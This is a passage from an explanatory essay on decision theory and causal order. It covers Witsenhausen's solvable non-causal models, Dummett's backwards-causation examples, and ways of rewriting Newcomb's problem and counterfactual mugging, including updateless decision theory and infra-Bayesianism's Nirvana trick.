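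"Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent" proves that with a Deutsch loop, which sends information back in time, both quantum and classical computers can solve exactly the PSPACE problems in polynomial time. If the loop required a single consistent history instead of a probability distribution, finding one would be only an NP problem, so the extra power depends on Deutsch's use of probabilities. Planning in a finite-horizon POMDP is a PSPACE problem, so a computer with a Deutsch loop could do it in polynomial time, even though the POMDP itself assumes that no such loop exists.

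### Decisions in no fixed order

In 1971, Hans Witsenhausen set out to model teams in which nobody fixes the order of decisions in advance. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2020) adapts his model to games.

In Witsenhausen's model, each agent acts once, so a person who acts on three days counts as three agents. The model doesn't set an order in which agents act. It specifies only what each agent learns, which may depend on chance and on what the other agents do. A policy turns what an agent learns into an action, which gives one equation per agent. We have to solve these equations together, instead of following branches from the start as we would in a game tree, and they may have no solution, one or several.

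He distinguished two properties of such a model:

- It is *solvable* if, for every combination of policies and every result of chance, exactly one set of actions satisfies all the equations.
- It is *causal* if we can always put the agents in an order such that what each one learns depends only on chance and on the agents before it.

The order of decisions in a causal model can vary. In *Games in Product Form* (2024), Don Juan telephones one of two former lovers to propose marriage and calls the other if she refuses. His choice determines which woman answers first, but nobody learns anything from a later decision. A POMDP is a causal model with a fixed order. *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* (2021) points out that whether an order exists in Witsenhausen's model depends on what the agents learn, whereas in Pearl's causal graphs the order is part of the graph.

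Witsenhausen proved that every causal model is solvable, because we can solve its equations one at a time in the right order. The model with the agent that sees its own future bit is not solvable, and neither is a model with two agents who each see the other's action. If both agents copy what they see, there are two solutions. If one copies and the other does the opposite, there are none.

With three agents, however, a model can be solvable without being causal. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each choose 0 or 1, and each may get a signal:

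| Who gets a signal | When |
|---|---|
| Alice | Bob chooses 1 and Carol chooses 0 |
| Bob | Carol chooses 1 and Alice chooses 0 |
| Carol | Alice chooses 1 and Bob chooses 0 |

Each of the three people has four policies, because they can choose either bit with a signal and either bit without one. We can find the outcome for any of the 64 combinations by starting with what each person would choose without a signal. If the three choices are the same, nobody gets a signal and these choices are final. If they differ, exactly one person gets a signal. That person's final choice is the one they make with a signal, and the other two choices stay the same.

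For example, suppose Alice chooses 1 unless she gets a signal, while Bob and Carol choose 1 only if they get one. Without signals, the choices would be 1, 0 and 0. Carol would then get a signal and choose 1, so the outcome is 1, 0 and 1. This outcome is stable because Carol's choice doesn't affect her own signal, and nobody else can get one at the same time, because any two signals would require the third person to choose both 0 and 1.

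Every combination of policies therefore has exactly one consistent history, but nobody can go first. Whoever went first would need to know whether there was a signal, which depends on choices the other two haven't made yet. The method for finding the outcome doesn't help them, because it needs everyone's policy as input. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) describes the model as a clapping game. Three people sit around a table with their eyes closed, and each reaches out to the left or to the right. If two hands meet, the third person hears the clap.

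Physicists have since studied the same structure without assuming a global order of time. In Baumeler and Wolf's framework, each party sits in a closed laboratory, receives a value, performs any operation on it and sends a value out. The framework requires only that the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parties do. *Device-independent test of causal order and relations to fixed-points* (2015) shows that a process without randomness meets this requirement if its equations have exactly one solution for every choice of local operations, which is Witsenhausen's solvability in another form. Such processes always fit some order when there are two parties, but may fit none when there are three. A standard example of one that fits none is the Lugano process, whose equations are those for Alice, Bob and Carol if we swap the names of two of its parties.

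Some random processes pass the test only because their paradoxes cancel out. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent sees the bit it will choose or the opposite one. If the agent chooses whatever bit it sees, the probabilities add up to 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, which averages to 1. If the coin lands on the first case 51% of the time, the total is 1.02. With a fair coin and one agent, the process is harmless because it only supplies a random bit. But Baumeler and Wolf find that with more parties, some processes depend on this kind of exact balance and have no harmless description. They consider such fine-tuning unnatural and define a narrower class of processes without it.

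### Why one agent with a memory is different

None of this helps a single agent that acts once. Dourdent and colleagues show that if every policy must have exactly one consistent history, what the agent sees can't depend on its action.

The argument extends to an agent that acts many times and remembers what it sees. Suppose nothing is random, and two lists of actions are the same up to time t but lead to different observations at t, the first to a green light and the second to a red one. Suppose also that the agent's policy is to follow the part the lists share, then continue with the second list if the light is green and with the first otherwise. If the agent follows the first list, the light is green, so it should have followed the second. If it follows the second list, the light is red and it should have followed the first, so no history is consistent with the policy.

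So if an agent can remember its observations and follow any policy without contradiction, its later actions can't affect its earlier observations, and the action form must hold for everything it sees. Alice, Bob and Carol avoid the problem because none of them sees anything that their own choice affects.

### Dancing for a hunt that is over

Philosophers call the strategy in this proof *bilking*. If someone claims that a later event causes an earlier one, we can wait until the earlier event has happened and then try to prevent the later one. If we succeed, the later event was not the cause. If something always stops us, it seems more natural to conclude that the earlier event stops us, which is causation in the usual direction. Max Black used this argument to deny that an effect could come before its cause.

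Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, asked whether it could ever make sense to act so that something should already have happened. In his example, a father hears on the radio that a ship sank two hours ago with few survivors, and he prays that his son was among them. He is asking God to have saved his son when the ship sank, not to undo a death. God could have saved him then if he foresaw the prayer.

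One objection is that the son has either drowned or survived, so the prayer is either useless or unnecessary. Dummett answers that Londoners used the same argument against air-raid shelters during the Second World War. They said that a bomb was either going to kill you or it wasn't, so taking shelter was either useless or unnecessary. This ignores the possibility that you survive because you took shelter, and putting the argument in the past tense doesn't fix that flaw.

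His main example is a chief who dances to make his tribe's young men brave on a lion hunt. The men travel for two days, hunt for two and take two more to return. The chief dances for all six days, although the hunt is over after four. When we object, he cites experience. An earlier chief danced for only four days each time, with disastrous results. The present chief twice fell ill after the fourth day, and both times the young men turned out to have been cowards.

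Dummett then lets us try to bilk the chief. We ask him to dance after observers have reported that the young men were cowards. Several things might happen:

- He dances, and the report is true. This weakens the link between dancing and bravery, but a few failures need not destroy it.
- His legs won't move. We can then say that bravery makes the dancing possible, and not the other way round.
- A snake bites him, or a neighbouring tribe attacks. One such accident could be a coincidence, but a long series of them would need an explanation.
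- He dances, and it turns out later that somebody had bribed the observers to lie.

If the last outcome is common enough, the chief can keep believing that his dancing works, but he must then treat his own dancing as a reason to distrust the observers. Dummett concludes that nobody can hold all three of these beliefs: that the action makes the earlier event more likely, that one is free to perform it, and that one can find out, independently of what one intends to do, whether the event happened. Most people would give up one of the first two, but Dummett found no argument that would force someone to do so rather than give up the third.

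The chief is in nearly the same position as the agent with the bit, except that he learns about the past from a report that may be wrong. Suppose the young men were brave exactly when he dances afterwards, and he dances exactly when the observers report cowardice. If he dances, the men were brave and the report was false. If he doesn't, they were cowards and the report was again false. A consistent history exists, but only if the observers are wrong every time. Under postselection, this would happen even if they were normally right 99% of the time, just as the careful agent with the bit would always make a mistake. The example shows that if an agent is free to react to evidence about the past, backwards causation would make that evidence unreliable when the agent tried to use it.

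Later philosophers have disagreed about how much the agent may know. Garrett argues in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past* (2016) that we need not limit the agent's knowledge at all. In *Defending Backwards Causation against the Objection from the Ignorance Condition* (2018), Hasan denies that Dummett's defence works only when the agent doesn't know whether the earlier event occurred. Garrett's *Max Black and Backwards Causation* (2022) discusses two arguments in Black's work, both of which Garrett thinks fail.

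The bit example partly supports Garrett. An agent that always chooses 1 sees a 1, knows what it will do and does it, without contradiction. Likewise, a one-boxer who can see the million still leaves the $1,000 behind. Knowledge of the past causes a contradiction only if the agent is also willing and able to act against it.

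## Rewriting a problem so that the order holds again

Few puzzles about prediction require an action to affect an earlier event. In most of them, the agent's character or program leads to both the prediction and the action. A modeller can often redescribe such a problem so that every event depends only on earlier ones, but each of the usual methods gives something up.

### Filling the box after the choice

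In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't see inside the opaque box until it has chosen, so the model without a hidden state can represent the box as if chance filled it after the choice. The problem then becomes an ordinary one-step decision process, and the best policy is to take one box.

The pretence fits the records perfectly. Of the 1,000 agents in the earlier example, 495 took one box and found it full. We can calculate this number as 99% of the 500 agents who faced a full box, or as 99% of the 500 who took one box. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) draw the second calculation, which starts from the decision, as a diagram with an arrow from the decision to the prediction. They point out that this arrow isn't causal, and that an arrow in the other direction wouldn't be either, because changing the prediction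 would not change the decision.

Causal decision theorists reject the rewriting for this reason. Suppose an experimenter tells each agent what to take, by tossing a coin that the predictor could not foresee. If half the boxes are full, the two models expect different averages:

| | Told to take one box | Told to take both |
|---|---|---|
| Box filled before the choice | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Box filled after the choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |

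The top row is correct because the coin has no connection with what the predictor did. The postponed model is right about agents who choose for themselves, but it is wrong about what happens when they are forced to choose differently. A one-boxer can answer that nobody is forcing this agent's choice, which returns us to the original dispute.

Postponement also requires that the box's contents not affect anything the agent sees before it chooses. If the agent looks inside first, the contents must be drawn before the choice, but drawing them requires knowing the choice. MacDermott and colleagues show this as a cycle of arrows. Even a weak clue violates the requirement. Suppose a friend lifts the box and says "heavy" or "light", and is right 60% of the time. If the predictor's accuracy is still 99%, agents who later take one box will have heard "heavy" about 60% of the time, and agents who later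 take both will have heard it about 40% of the time. In the postponed model, a later action would then change the probability of an earlier observation, so the action form of the assumption, which held in the original problem, would fail.

The rewriting also works only if the predictor is equally accurate whatever the agent's policy is. The predictor that Bell and colleagues describe knows the agent's probabilities but not how its random choice will turn out. An agent that takes one box 90% of the time will therefore find a full box 90% of the time, even when it happens to take both. An agent that always takes both will never find a full box, so no single probability of a full box after two-boxing fits both agents.

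### Choosing the policy first

A modeller can instead make the choice of policy the agent's only action. Before anything else happens, the agent specifies what it will do after every possible history, and the rest of the run follows without further choices. A prediction based on the policy then comes after the action that affects it, so the order holds again.

For example, the keeper always puts the tiger on the left if a certain unused entry in the agent's policy is "listen". An agent that fills in its entries one at a time, judging each by what it would achieve if used, ignores its effect on the keeper. An agent that compares whole policies can write "listen" in the unused entry, open the right-hand door immediately and collect 10 points.

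The best policy may require an action that looks bad when the agent has to take it. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* is the standard example. An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent hears about the arrangement only after the coin lands on tails.

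| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the coin flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, but after tails, paying only loses $100. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing. Paying can't cause the coin to have landed on heads, and it gives an agent that has already seen tails no evidence of a better outcome.

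The policy form of the assumption fails here because the prize on heads depends on the entry for tails, which the agent doesn't use on heads, so the usual proof that the best plan stays best doesn't apply.

*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends paying. An updateless agent compares policies using the probabilities it had before it saw anything. It still responds to what it sees, because its policy can specify different actions for heads and tails. MacDermott and colleagues point out that choosing a policy instead of an action is not enough to make an agent pay. An agent that compares the two policies in the table but counts only the tails column still refuses.

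Nesov notes that an agent who knew about the game beforehand could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused to pay. He rules this out by having the agent learn of the game too late. He also stipulates that the agent will never meet the predictor again. If such offers came regularly, an agent known to pay would gain an average of $4,950 each time. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that most people would agree to pay in that case.

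One commenter on Nesov's post defended paying even once. If the coin had landed on heads and the predictor had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but I worked out that you would have refused to pay," you would wish you had been the sort of person who pays. Another commenter replied that the coin had in fact landed on tails, so the prize was no longer possible. The calculation before the toss shows which policy is better to have, but it doesn't prove that an agent who never had a chance to choose its policy in advance should act as if it had.

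An updateless agent also needs to know which starting probabilities to use. Another reader imagined a second predictor that pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the first one. If the agent will meet the second predictor with probability x and the first with probability 1 − x, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − x) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × x, so refusing is better if x is above about 0.33. By the time the first predictor asks for the $100, the agent knows which one it has met, but an updateless agent's choice can still depend on how likely it originally was to meet the other.

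The number of policies is another problem. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and two possible observations, and acts ten times, starting with an action. Its policy needs one entry for the first action, two for the second (one for each possible observation), four for the third, and so on up to 512 for the tenth. That makes 1,023 entries, not counting entries for histories that the agent can't reach by following its own policy. With two choices for each entry, there are 2 to the power of 1,023 policies, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷.

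In an ordinary POMDP, a computer could easily do backward induction here, since it would need to compare only about 700,000 values. But that method generally doesn't work when the policy's unused entries affect what happens. Some problems have enough structure for another shortcut, as when a predictor reads only one entry, but making the policy the first move doesn't provide one.

### Adding the policy to the graph

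A causal graph can include both the policy and the action, so the modeller doesn't have to choose between them. In a *mechanised* causal graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's policy, and for a prediction, it is the predictor's rule for making it.

For Newcomb's problem, MacDermott and colleagues draw one arrow from the policy to the action and another from the policy to the prediction's mechanism, which in turn determines the prediction. The action and the prediction together determine the winnings. Every arrow now represents a causal influence, and the graph has no cycle. The different decision theories correspond to different operations on it:

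- **Conditioning on the action** makes one-boxing evidence of a policy that the predictor would have rewarded, so the agent takes one box.
- **Intervening on the action** cuts the arrow from the policy to the action. The action then tells us nothing about the prediction, so the agent takes both boxes.
- **Intervening on the policy** changes the action and the prediction together, so the agent takes one box.

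The graph can also avoid the cycle that arises when the agent sees the contents first. MacDermott and colleagues recommend that an accurate prediction always depend on the policy and never directly on the action. A predictor that simulates the agent's response to a full box follows this rule.

An experimenter could in principle intervene on a policy by assigning policies to agents at random and then letting the predictor study them. The self-driving car company needed an experiment of this kind. It could have used careful cars in some cities and aggressive ones in others, then waited for the other drivers to adjust, instead of having one car choose a style each morning.

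The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy is harder, because intervening on the agent's policy could mean two things. If we change only the output of this agent's machine, the agent should defect. *Functional decision theory* instead uses a logical counterfactual, which changes the program's output wherever the program runs, so the agent should cooperate.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Playing against a copy |
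|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The last two rows differ only when the agent faces its copy. MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how a functional agent would learn from experience what would happen if its program gave a different result. They suggest that updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute, since it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities. The two approaches seem to lead to different choices only in disputed cases such as the smoking lesion problem.

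The graph makes the disagreement clearer but doesn't settle it, because a modeller must still decide which arrows leave the policy and which variable the agent controls. MacDermott and colleagues also consider only problems with one decision. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses mechanised graphs for games, with an arrow from a mechanism to an agent's policy if the agent's best choice of policy depends on that mechanism. If two players each choose a best response to the other's policy, there may be arrows both ways between their policies. These arrows form a cycle between the policies, even if the graph of events has no cycles.

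### One hypothesis for each prediction

*Infra-Bayesianism* lets an agent model its environment as independent of its policy and still choose as if the environment depended on it. adamShimi, in an introduction to the theory, credits it to Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. They start from the premise that the real world is usually too complicated for an agent to describe exactly, not least because the world contains the agent. A hypothesis in their theory can therefore be a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to the members. The agent judges each policy by its lowest expected reward across the set and picks the policy for which that reward is highest.

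Suppose one lever pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent pulls the second because its worst case is 0.4 instead of 0.3. As Kosoy explained in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), the agent's expected reward will be at least the worst-case value as long as the true environment is in the set.

To represent a predictor, Kosoy and Appel use what they call the *Nirvana trick*. They write down a separate environment for each policy that the predictor might have expected. In each one, the prediction is a fixed fact that the agent can't change. They then add a rule that the agent gets an unlimited reward ("Nirvana") if it ever does something that the prediction ruled out. With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem becomes:

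| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. It never receives the unlimited reward, which is there only to keep a wrong prediction from being the worst case. Each column is an ordinary environment that satisfies both forms of the assumption. The dependence on the policy comes from the last column, because a different policy has a different worst case.

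The same method makes the agent pay in counterfactual mugging, even after it has seen tails. An infra-Bayesian agent that sees tails still counts the value it expected from heads, which an ordinary Bayesian agent would discard. Each outcome has a weight of one half, so the $10,000 prize on heads adds $5,000 if the predictor expected the agent to pay, while paying $100 on tails subtracts $50.

| After tails | Predictor expected payment | Predictor expected refusal | Worst case |
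|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $5,000 − $50 = $4,950 | Unlimited | $4,950 |
| Refuse | Unlimited | $0 | $0 |

The essay *belief functions and decision theory* proves that an agent that updates in this way always agrees with the plan it would have made at the start. It also proves that, for a single environment that responds to the policy, the agent makes the same choice as an updateless agent. Anyone who thinks the agent should refuse will object to counting the $5,000 when the agent knows that the coin landed on tails, so the trick doesn't offer an independent reason to pay.

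The reward has to be unlimited because a wrong prediction may be very unlikely to be exposed. If the coin lands on tails only once in a million tosses, an agent that would pay loses almost $10,000 on average when the predictor wrongly expects refusal. The agent can expose the error only when the coin lands on tails, so a finite bonus would have to be about $10 billion to make up for the loss.

If the agent has no chance of contradicting the prediction, even an unlimited reward doesn't help. Suppose the agent can see into the box, and a perfect predictor puts $1 million in it only if the agent would take one box on finding it full. The agent's policy is to take one box if it sees the million and both if it doesn't. In one environment, the predictor expected the agent to take both boxes whatever it saw. The box is empty, so the agent takes both, as predicted, and gets $1,000. It would have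 contradicted the prediction only if it had seen a full box, which never happens in this environment. Its worst case is therefore no better than that of an agent that always takes both.

The essay calls a problem *pseudocausal* if every wrong prediction leaves the agent some chance of reaching a situation where it would contradict that prediction. Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging are pseudocausal, and so is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem if the predictor occasionally makes mistakes. With a perfect predictor, rewriting the problem fails when the agent must accept a loss in a good situation to make that situation possible, because a wrong prediction keeps the agent out of it. Rewriting still works when the agent accepts a loss in a bad situation to prevent it, because a wrong prediction puts the agent there.

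One way to extend the theory to the remaining cases is to treat the full box as possible but infinitely unlikely, while still counting the unlimited reward. Another is to drop the reward and specify directly which outcomes each policy could lead to. This is mathematically simpler in some ways, but it makes the environment explicitly depend on the policy again.

The trick also covers only deterministic policies, so any randomness an agent wants to use, such as a coin toss, must come from its environment. Changes to the policy in the distant future must have little effect on the present. The trick can handle a predictor that fills today's box if the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not one that requires this in every round forever. It also needs a separate environment for each policy, which means 2^1,023 environments in the ten-step problem.

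### A program that takes one box

Kosoy said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that infra-Bayesianism basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar paradoxes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal et al., 2026) presents what it describes as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent.

They gave it a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one:

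| | Predicted one box | Predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both | 11 | 1 |

The predictor reads the agent's policy, which takes one box with probability p. If the predictor's accuracy is α, it predicts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). This equals p for a perfect predictor and one half for a predictor that guesses. The policy is therefore worth

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

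Raising p changes this value at a rate of 20α − 11, which is positive when α is above 0.55. The agent should therefore always take one box when α is above 0.55 and always take both when it is below. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing is worth 9 and two-boxing is worth 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each accuracy and earned the reward given by the formula.

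This experiment mainly shows that choosing the policy first works in a problem small enough to search. The program had nothing to learn, because it already had the full table of payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depended on the policy. It calculated the value of each policy on a list of candidates and picked the one with the highest value. The paper does not describe using the Nirvana trick, since the program's model of the environment takes the policy as a direct input. Worst-case choice also seems to make no difference, because there was no uncertainty about the environment. Any program that compared whole policies using the same model would have taken one box.

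Worst-case choice did matter in a separate test with two levers. In "risky" worlds, the lever that usually gave the higher reward sometimes lost the agent 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that expected only 1% to be risky fell short of the best possible policy by a median of 610 points, compared with 10 for the more cautious infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, that caution left the infra-Bayesian agent 40 points short, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations.

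All these experiments involve single-step choices in problems without states. Aryal and colleagues leave decisions over several steps to future work, so the program does not yet cover the kind of problem that POMDPs were designed for.
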